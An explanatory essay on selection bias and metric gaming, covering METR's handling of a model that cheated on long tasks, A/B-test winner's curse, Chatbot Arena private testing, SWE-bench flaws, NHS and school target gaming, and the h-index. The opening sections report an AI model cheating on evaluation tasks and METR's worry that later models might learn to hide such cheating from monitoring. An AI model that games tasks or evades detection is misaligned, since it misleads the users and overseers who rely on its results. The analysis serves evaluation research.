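To see how one set of runs can produce such different answers, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. Suppose also that the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds at 16 hours:

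cheating as failure: 16 × 3/7 ≈ 7 hours

cheating discarded: 16 × 3/3 = 16 hours

cheating as success: 16 × 7/3 ≈ 37 hours

METR's real estimates differ even more, partly because few of its tasks are long enough to test the model's limit. The figures of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations far beyond the longest tasks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

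Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as asked, which is what most users care about. It probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, because it might have failed some of them. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model cheats on a typical selection of tasks, but the results on difficulty suggest that models cheat more when honest work is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no attempts for several of the most informative long tasks.

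The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review its post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

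METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and OpenAI had passed them on. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy for honesty, and training models to lower that rate could produce models that cheat less or models that hide it better. METR says an outside tester can't tell which has happened from an ordinary pre-release evaluation, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

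## Selection errors in product tests and model rankings

Companies that test product changes or compare AI models can often measure the winner again, so they can check how large the optimizer's curse is in practice.

### Adding up a year of successful tests

Internet companies usually test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. They launch the changes that do clearly better. A team may later add up the estimated gains to show what it achieved.

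Suppose a company tests 100 changes. Their true effects on yearly profit average zero with a standard deviation of £100,000, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The company launches every change with an estimated gain above £200,000, which is about eight of them. On average, the estimated gains of the launched changes total £2.1 million, but their true gains total only £1.0 million. The underestimates that would offset the overestimates mostly belong to changes the company rejected.

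Testing each change on four times as many users would halve the errors. If the company also halved its threshold to £100,000, it would report £3.0 million for a true gain of £2.4 million, so the overstatement would fall from 100% to 25%. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, proves that launching changes with high estimates leads a company to overstate their total impact.

An early correction came from Airbnb, where Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, estimated the overstatement of the total so that a company could subtract it. Each test, launched or not, adds this much to the expected overstatement:

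s × φ((c − G) ÷ s)

Here G is the true effect, s is the standard deviation of the error, c is the launch threshold and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The amount is largest when the true effect is at the threshold, because whether the company launches then depends only on luck. Nobody knows G, so the method uses the estimate in its place. In the example, this would subtract about £1.2 million from the reported £2.1 million, leaving slightly less than the true total.

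The method needs no prior, but it corrects only the total and doesn't show which launches were disappointing. When a reader asked Andrew Gelman about Airbnb's work, he recommended a multilevel model instead, in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. Such a model uses the tests themselves to estimate how much true effects vary, then shrinks each estimate accordingly.

### Meta's test of shrinkage

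Ordinary shrinkage gives all equally noisy estimates the same weight. If a few changes are far better than the rest, it shrinks their estimates too much. The method in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed at Meta, avoids this by letting the assumed variance of the true effect depend on the estimate M:

assumed variance = (M² + τ) ÷ 4

Here τ is the variance of true effects, which Meta estimates from past experiments, and the prior mean is zero. If τ and the error variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate. The hybrid method reduces an estimate of 1 to 0.33 but an estimate of 10 only to 9.6. This is sensible if extreme results usually come from unusually effective changes, but if they come from faulty data, the method barely corrects the estimates that most need it.

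Meta compared the methods on 167 real experiments that it had repeated with new samples. The raw estimates differed from the repeated results by an average of 0.128 percentage points. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this gap to 0.112 points, and the hybrid method reduced it to 0.101, 21% less than for the raw estimates. Chance errors in the repeated results contribute to all three gaps, so the hybrid method probably reduced the average distance from the true effects by more than 21%.

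The paper also claims better confidence intervals, but the evidence for this comes from simulations. On the real experiments, the 2025 version reports that the nominal 90% intervals already had 92% coverage without correction, so there was no shortfall to fix. With either kind of shrinkage, coverage was 91%.

### Three questions about a winner

The right correction depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose an online shop tests two checkout pages. Page A truly earns £5.00 per visitor and page B £5.20, but the test puts A at £5.50 and B at £5.10, so the shop picks A. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities:

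| Question | Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the estimate from what the chosen page earns? | M(picked) − G(picked) | £0.50 |
| How far is it from what the best page would earn? | M(picked) − G(best) | £0.30 |
| How much did the shop lose by its choice? | G(best) − G(picked) | £0.20 |

The £0.50 is always the sum of the other two amounts. Unless the shop is certain to pick the better page, the expected loss from its choice is above zero. An estimate that is right on average for the chosen page is therefore too low, on average, for the better page.

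Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations. One of them, *cross-fitting*, picks the winner on one half of the visitors and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. It worked best when the options were similar. If the halves produce different winners, the average mixes two options, which matters little when they are almost equally good. A *bootstrap* correction draws many new samples from the existing data, measures how much selection inflates the winner's estimate in them and subtracts that amount. It did better at estimating the value of the best option when the options differed by a small or moderate amount. With large differences, the uncorrected estimate was best, because the better option nearly always won and a correction mainly added noise.

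The loss from choosing the wrong page depends only on which page the shop picks. To keep that loss small, the shop should use all the data to compare the pages and pick the one with the higher raw average. Correcting the winner's estimate afterwards can't recover the £0.20. Corrections also usually make an estimate less precise, so the shop may no longer be confident that a new page beats its current one.

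The main simulations involved only 20 to 100 people. A difference that is hard to detect with 100 people may be obvious with 100,000, so a website shouldn't copy the effect sizes at which Berman and colleagues switch methods.

All these corrections assume that the estimates were unbiased before anyone selected among them. This is true when a company gives every user in a group the same version and compares averages. It may not be true when an algorithm chooses separately for each person. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for the placement of refugees in cities. Nobody observes how a refugee sent to one city would have done in another, so researchers often use a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. In the paper's simulation, no placement rule could beat random assignment, but a standard method still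 reported that its placements raised employment by about 60%.

Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. Models fitted to each half can make the same systematic mistakes, so placements that look good because of those mistakes still pass the check. A safer method uses only the outcomes of refugees whom chance had already sent to the city the algorithm would have chosen. The simulation doesn't show that real placement programmes failed, and one team whose work Bastani and colleagues criticised has since used such a method to establish its gains. But of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a model to fill in the outcomes.

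### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI companies face a similar selection problem when they choose which version of a model to release. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena allowed companies to test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 variants from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from universities.

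To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies that the errors had a standard deviation of about 11 points, as expected from about 1,000 votes.

If the variants are equally good, the expected inflation from publishing the best one is the average highest of that many standard normal draws, multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors:

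| Variants tested | Average highest draw | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues published much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

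The two sides are partly measuring different things. Gaining 100 points by picking the best of 10 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and gaining 50 from the best of 20 requires about 27. Voting noise accounts for only about 11, so the rest would have to come from real differences between the variants. Such differences are plausible, since two different versions of a larger model submitted by Singh and colleagues scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that luck alone would rarely produce.

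If the published score combines old and new votes, the new votes only gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. A score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be inflated by about 7 points after another 2,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Discarding the votes the developer used to choose the variant would remove the bias at once.

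Even with fresh votes, some variants may really please voters more than others. LMArena considers private testing beneficial because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are instead adapting their models to the Arena. In one experiment, they replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions that resembles the Arena's, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. The experiment shows that a model can get better at Arena-style questions without getting much better in general, but it doesn't show how much commercial developers have exploited this.

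LMArena also denies favouring large companies, and says that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which submits models to the Arena. Singh and colleagues recommend allowing each company perhaps three private variants at a time and publishing every score. Publication would be particularly useful if the variants were nearly identical, because a high score is weak evidence when it is the best of 27 attempts by essentially the same model, and readers can allow for this only if they know about the other attempts.

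### Models that keep their own best changes

A developer on a leaderboard makes one selection before a release, but some AI systems select repeatedly. They propose a change to their own instructions, score it on a set of questions, keep it if the score improves and start again from the new version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far these scores can be trusted.

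Hu and Tang had small Qwen models from Alibaba sort general questions by type, sort bank customers' queries and solve school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang used the same questions for scoring in every round, and also measured accuracy on 600 other questions that played no part in the selection.

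The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the model's accuracy on the other questions with 16 scoring questions, but only 1 to 5 points above it with 256. The gap is larger with fewer questions because chance affects the score more. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its score has a standard deviation of about 11 points on 16 random questions and 2.7 points on 256. On the bank queries, models with 16 scoring questions appeared to improve by 12.5 points, but their accuracy on the other questions changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

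Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a change:

- A significance test, which accepts a new version only if it wins on clearly more of the questions where the two versions differ.
- A confirmation rule, which picks the best version on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current one on the other half.
- A shrinkage rule, which adjusts the measured gains using results from an earlier trial.

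None of the stricter rules produced better final instructions than keeping the highest-scoring ones. With 16 questions, the confirmation rule ended 1.6 points lower on average and the shrinkage rule 2.1 points lower, although both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task because it rejected too many good changes. Stricter rules did improve single decisions when Hu and Tang used fresh questions, so the problem seems to come from reusing the same questions.

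Hu and Tang suggest a possible reason, which they call *lock-in*, though they don't claim to have proved it. Suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 60% but was lucky and answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% would need at least 13 correct answers to replace it. If the two versions' luck is independent, the new one has only about a 13% chance of doing that. A stricter rule would require an even higher score. But rewrites of the same instructions often get the same questions right, so the new version may share some of the luck.

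A larger set of scoring questions reduced the error more reliably but required more evaluations. It also led to better final instructions for sorting questions, but not for mathematics. Researchers can correct the reported gain with fewer extra evaluations by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the system has never used for selection. This adds about a tenth to the number of evaluations and removes the average bias. The typical error falls from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains they want to measure. The extra questions make the reported gain more accurate but don't help the system choose better changes.

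Hu and Tang found the same problem in their own system and in GEPA, an existing program that rewrites instructions for language models. With 16 questions for selection, GEPA's reported improvement on the bank queries was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was about 1.2.

### When the questions themselves are faulty

Repeating a test with faulty questions only makes the wrong result more precise. SWE-bench Verified, a prominent example, contains 500 problems based on real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. A model has to fix each bug without seeing the tests that check its work.

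OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

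The 64 runs made chance errors very small, and consistent failure helped OpenAI choose which problems to audit. But a model can fail consistently because a problem is hard or because it is impossible, so engineers had to read the problems to tell which. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark, and the real share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these problems, the tests required an option that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it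 remembered the option from a later version of the software.

Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve a problem from its description, while remembered solutions raise scores. On a faulty problem, a model may pass only if it remembers the original fix. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore produce a difference of that size, though this doesn't show that it caused the rise. A model that remembers a solution may be doing exactly what the user asked, unlike an agent that tampers with tests.

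Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search for remembered solutions found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This suggests that memorisation is less of a problem there, but the search can't detect tests that reject correct solutions.

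## Targets in hospitals, schools and research

Targets in hospitals and schools are harder to test than a doubtful benchmark, which OpenAI could check problem by problem before recommending a different one. A government can't rerun a year of medical care or teaching without its targets, so researchers look for a comparison that policy created by accident, such as a neighbouring country without the target or a year in which the pass mark was lower.

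### Gaming in the English health service

In 2000 the National Health Service (NHS) in England allowed hospitals to keep patients waiting up to 18 months for non-emergency treatment. The government then lowered the limit to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Under a regime that critics called "targets and terror", officials checked each hospital every month and published the results. Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, and managers of successful ones gained more freedom.

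*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that by March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months. The share waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had such a regime. English ambulance services also had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but three years later even the worst reported nearly 70%.

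Bevan and Hood then collected evidence that some of the gains were false or came at patients' expense:

- Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.
- Government auditors found that nine NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Later spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three.
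- Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside an emergency department until the staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Some hospitals met a limit on waits for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

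In the inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. These figures come from different targets and kinds of check, so they don't show how common gaming was across the whole service. Hospitals supplied much of the information used to rate them, but nobody audited the data systematically.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the official figures. In 2004–05, emergency departments officially dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported a visit that short, so the official figure was probably too high. Patients' reports still showed an improvement, since only 69% had reported a visit that short two years earlier.

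### England compared with Scotland

Bevan and Hood's evidence establishes that gaming happened, but not whether patients were better or worse off overall. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, studied that question by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. The Scottish government didn't publish waiting times for each hospital or punish managers for long ones. The estimated effect of the English regime is the change in England minus the change in Scotland:

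average wait: −1 − 12 = −13 days

wait that one patient in ten exceeded: −7 − 48 = −55 days

These changes leave out a small trend common to both countries. Most of the effect is therefore a deterioration that England avoided, and it counts as a benefit only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues think this likely, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path. Allowing for differences in spending, staffing and medical need made the estimates slightly larger. An earlier comparison, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the results varied depending on whether it used published or unpublished data, but the share of patients with long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both.

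English hospitals shortened their waits without treating fewer people. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or length of stay. Short waits grew by about a day, which might mean that hospitals were delaying urgent cases to treat the people who had waited longest. But Propper and colleagues found no sign that patients were arriving with more complications.

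Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland. Among emergency patients with heart attacks, the death rate fell by 2.1 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 15.8%. Within England, however, death rates were unrelated to how much pressure the target put on a hospital, so the fall doesn't show that the target saved lives.

Propper and colleagues measured this pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless it treated them within the next three months. This share was about 10 percentage points higher at a hospital under heavy pressure than at one under light pressure. The hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter (the average hospital admitted 4,000), removed about 180 more from its waiting list and suspended about 70 more. Suspension paused the waiting time of patients who were supposedly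 unfit for treatment or unable to attend.

The data can't distinguish hospitals that kept their waiting lists accurate, by removing patients who had died or had the operation elsewhere, from hospitals that cheated by removing patients who still needed it. Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals and suspensions either reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect patients' health overall, but acknowledge that their health measures cover only people whom hospitals treated. Those measures would miss a patient who was removed from a list and never had an operation. They would also miss an eye patient who went blind, because the study measured deaths. The study is good evidence that the targets shortened long waits without a large increase in deaths, but it can't rule out the kind of harm that Bevan and Hood describe.

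### Four hours in the emergency department

From 2004, another target required English emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95% in 2010. The rule applied to every hospital at once, and nobody had systematically collected waiting times beforehand, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, constructed one from the pattern of waiting times in 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013.

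A graph of those times has a large spike just before four hours. According to IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), more than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Gruber and colleagues assumed that the target didn't affect visits shorter than three hours or longer than six hours and 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to those visits and used it to estimate what the middle of the graph would look like without a target. Comparing this estimate with the actual times implies that the target shortened visits in the middle range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who left before the deadline but would otherwise have left after it.

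The effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because patients with long visits tend to be more seriously ill. Suppose that without the target, 60 patients would leave in the fourth hour and 2% of them would die within a month. Another 40 would leave later, and 4% of them would die. If the target moves 20 of the later group into the fourth hour without affecting anyone's health, the death rate among the 80 patients who now leave in that hour should be

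(60 × 2% + 20 × 4%) ÷ 80 = 2.5%

If the actual rate is 2.15%, the target has reduced deaths by 14%. Gruber and colleagues found the same reduction in the real data, equal to about 0.4 percentage points. After a year the difference was 0.3 points, or 3%, so some patients who survived the first month because of the target died later in the year. IFS calculates that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Gruber and colleagues kept the estimates of 21 minutes and 14% in the version they published in 2023.

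The calculation assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried were as likely to die as those who still stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried the patients who looked safest, the estimate of lives saved would be too high. Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption using patient characteristics that the target couldn't change. The hurried patients were about as old as expected and equally likely to have come by ambulance. Their past health was slightly worse, which would make the estimate too low. But these characteristics explain only about 6% of the variation in who died, so doctors may have noticed signs of danger that the tests missed. The assumption is more plausible because doctors seldom had much choice about whom to hurry. A typical department had only three or four patients near the deadline in any hour and about as many doctors.

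Hospitals also met the deadline in ways that look like gaming. Admissions to wards rose by 12%, and the extra patients received little further treatment there. Gruber and colleagues think many were "placeholders", whom doctors admitted mainly to meet the deadline. These admissions raised the cost per patient by about 5%.

They also tested whether deaths had fallen because of the admissions or the shorter waits. Waits and deaths fell most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, but admissions rose no more for them than for other patients. When the wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much. Patients with sepsis, strokes and other conditions that need quick treatment benefited most, and there was no benefit for several cancers, where a few hours make little difference. A separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, described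 in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. The study was observational, so other differences between patients who waited and patients who didn't could explain the result.

Bevan and Hood listed a peak at four hours among the signs of gaming. Gruber and colleagues estimated that staff had misrecorded the time in fewer than 1% of cases, which suggests that most of the patients in the peak did leave sooner. But their data are from almost a decade later, when most hospitals met the target or came close. Records may have been less accurate in the first years of the target, and the benefit may have been smaller by December 2019, when only 79.8% of patients left within four hours.

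### Chicago's altered answer sheets

School targets have an advantage for researchers because pupils can take a second test. Teachers may fill in the answers to the first test themselves. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of this in Chicago's public schools. They used the scores of pupils in grades 3 to 7 (about 8 to 13 years old) on the Iowa Test, a multiple-choice exam, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*

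They combined two signs of cheating. One is a sharp rise in a class's scores that disappears the following year. The other is an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to several questions in a row, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign alone could be innocent, since a class may have a lucky day and pupils who had the same lesson may make the same mistakes. But suppose that 5% of classes have a suspicious rise and 5% have suspicious answers. If the two were unrelated, only 0.25% of classes would have both. If 2% have both, chance can't explain most of them. Good teaching can't either, because its benefits shouldn't vanish within a year or be greatest on the hard questions.

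Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. They call this a minimum because their method can't detect subtler help, such as extra time. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. After Chicago began placing schools on probation in 1996 if too few pupils reached the national standard in reading, cheating became more common in low-scoring classes.

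In 2002 the school system tested the method by giving a new exam under close supervision to more than 100 classes. Some had been flagged for cheating, some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and others were chosen at random. Scores fell sharply in the flagged classes but largely held in the other two groups. If the large gains had been due to luck, scores would also have fallen in the high-gain classes without suspicious answers, so the retest is strong evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

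### Kentucky's and Texas's missing gains

Teachers can also raise scores without breaking any rules, by drilling pupils on the kinds of question the test usually contains. A held-out test, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), can reveal this. The American federal government gives NAEP to a sample of pupils in each state and does not reward or punish schools for the results.

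Kentucky introduced its own tests in the early 1990s and paid bonuses to schools that improved. In a 1998 report for the research organisation RAND, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the state's results on these tests with its results on a national test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil past about three-quarters of the original group. Kentucky's reading scores on the national test hardly changed. In mathematics, gains on the state test were roughly four times as large as those on the national test.

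Gains on the two tests could reasonably differ if Kentucky's test covered material that the national test left out. But Kentucky had partly modelled its test on the national one, so real gains in reading should have appeared on both. Pupils may also have tried less hard on the national test, which didn't count. That would explain lower scores, but not why scores failed to rise, unless effort was also falling.

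Texas produced a similar result. In 2000 Stephen Klein and three colleagues at RAND compared results on the state's test and the national one from 1994 to 1998, and found much larger gains on the state test. The gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils also narrowed quickly on the state test, while the national test showed no such progress. Texas officials pointed to another RAND report from the same year, in which David Grissmer and colleagues had ranked Texas first among the states on the national test when comparing pupils from similar families. The two reports are compatible, because Texas could have had relatively good schools even if its test results exaggerated how fast they were improving.

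### What happened to the Texas pupils later

If higher scores reflected only drilling, they should have helped pupils little in later life. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s to age 25. The state rated each school largely by the share of pupils who passed its exams, and raised the share needed to avoid the lowest rating, "Low Performing", by five percentage points a year. A school could therefore be safe one year and in danger the next without getting any worse, so Deming and colleagues could compare pupils in the same school who started a year or two apart.

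Scores on the state's exams rose in schools at risk of the lowest rating. Pupils from those years were later more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Nobody rewarded the schools for these later outcomes. The test gains therefore reflected something of lasting value to the pupils, even though the RAND comparison had suggested that Texas scores were inflated.

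Schools trying to earn a higher rating had no overall effect on their pupils' later lives, but their lowest-scoring pupils did much worse, with less education and lower earnings. The effects, which the magazine Education Next (2015) described as mixed, differed quite clearly by the kind of pressure on the school. Deming and colleagues found that schools close to a higher rating were more likely to place low-scoring pupils in special education, where their scores didn't count towards the rating.

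Arithmetic helps to explain why this would be more tempting near the higher rating. Suppose that 78 of a school's 100 pupils pass and it needs 80%. It can teach two more pupils to pass or exempt three who would fail, because 78 ÷ 97 is just over 80%. Another school with 100 pupils has 28 passes and needs 30%. It could also reach its target by teaching two more pupils to pass, but it would have to exempt seven. Exempting a pupil who would fail raises the pass rate nearly three times as much at the first school, while teaching one to pass raises it by the same amount at both.

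The study doesn't prove that accountability in general helps pupils at the weakest schools, because those schools may have had more room to improve by simple means, such as extra lessons in basic mathematics. In Chicago, similar pressure on low-scoring schools led some teachers to cheat. Teachers in the same school system could respond to the threat in both ways, some by giving extra lessons and others by changing pupils' answers.

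### The h-index and scientific prizes

In research, the measure is often based on citations, the references that other papers make to a scientist's work. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the best-known such measure, the h-index, in 2005. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if she has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each, but not 21 papers with at least 21 each. Universities and funders came to use it in hiring, promotion and grants.

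If Goodhart's law applies, the h-index should have become a worse guide to scientific quality as its use spread. Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner tested this in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) by comparing scientists' h-indexes with whether they had won awards that signal recognition by other scientists. They analysed millions of papers in biology, computer science, economics and physics, and found that the correlation between the h-index and these awards had fallen substantially.

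This is one of the few direct measurements of a metric losing its value over time, but the study doesn't show that using the metric caused the loss. Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in authorship. Teams have grown in many fields, and some particle physics papers have more than 3,000 authors. The h-index gives every author full credit. If 1,000 people co-author 100 papers that are each cited 100 times, they all have an h-index of at least 100, but prize committees can honour only a few of them. The correlation would then fall even if nobody had used the h-index in hiring.

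Koltun and Hafner also tried a version that divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. In the example, each author then gets 0.1 citations per paper, so every member of the collaboration scores zero. A scientist who had written 30 papers alone, each cited 30 times, would score 30 on both versions. The divided index kept much more of its correlation with awards than the original did, and it predicted awards better than the other measures they tested.

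This result suggests that the problem is how the h-index shares out credit among coauthors. If scientists had mainly inflated their h-indexes by citing themselves or trading citations with friends, dividing by the number of authors wouldn't have removed the inflation. Particle physicists work in large teams because their machines need them, but other researchers may add colleagues' names to papers as a favour, which raises everyone's h-index with no loss to anyone. Only the favours are a response to the measure. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare fields or countries where employers rely heavily on the h-index with others where they ignore it.

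Awards are also an imperfect standard. They come years after the work, usually go to team leaders, and may reflect fashion or connections. If committees had changed what they reward, the correlation could have fallen without any change in the h-index. The better performance of the divided index makes it less likely that such a change explains the whole decline. But it doesn't show that the divided index would remain reliable as a target, since few employers had yet given anyone a reason to raise it.

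### Cobras, rats and nails

Popular accounts of Goodhart's law often rely on weaker evidence. In the best-known story, British officials in colonial Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in a 2001 book, but nobody seems to have found a record from the time that confirms it.

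A similar episode in Hanoi is much better documented. The historian Michael Vann found records of a 1902 French colonial rat-control campaign that paid people for each tail they brought in. Officials soon saw live rats without tails in the city and discovered that some people were breeding rats.

The story of the Soviet nail factory, like the cobra story, is poorly documented. The factory supposedly made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners set its target by quantity, and a few gigantic ones when they set it by weight. *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, published a version of the giant nail as a cartoon. The cartoon shows that readers recognised the problem, but it isn't evidence of a real factory.

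But Soviet managers did game their targets. Bevan and Hood cite studies by the economists Alec Nove and Joseph Berliner that describe widespread neglect of quality, and managers who held back output because planners based next year's target on this year's result. In Nove's words, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The officials who supervised the factories often ignored or encouraged the gaming because their own work was judged by the same figures.

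### Why some targets worked

The studies don't support a simple rule that targets fail. They suggest that much depends on how the easiest way of raising the number compares with the work that the target is meant to encourage:

| Target | Useful response | Shortcut | Outcome outside the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for non-emergency treatment | Treat more patients | Remove or suspend patients | No rise in measured deaths |
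| Four hours in emergency departments | Treat patients sooner | Admit patients to stop the clock | Fewer deaths |
| Kentucky's state test | Teach the subject | Drill the usual questions | Little or no gain on the national test |
| Texas schools near the lowest rating | Teach more pupils to pass | Exempt pupils from the count | More degrees and higher earnings |
| Texas schools near a higher rating | Teach more pupils to pass | Exempt pupils from the count | No overall gain, and losses for the weakest |

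Waiting times have an advantage over test scores because a shorter wait is worth something in itself. A patient whom doctors hurry only to meet a deadline still gets treated sooner, whereas a pupil who learns to recognise the usual form of a question gains very little unless she also learns the subject. But hospitals can still neglect care that the target leaves out, as the multitask model predicts and as happened with the follow-up appointments for eye patients.

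The hospitals also had the means to respond honestly. NHS spending was rising, and the government announced its tighter limits years in advance, giving managers time to reorganise operating theatres and staff. Propper and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons for the success. They also suggest that the targets may have given NHS employees a shared mission, because most of society saw long waits as a problem. Their estimates allow for differences in spending between England and Scotland, but can't show whether the same target would have worked without the extra money. A hospital with no spare staff or beds might have relied much more on removing patients from its list.

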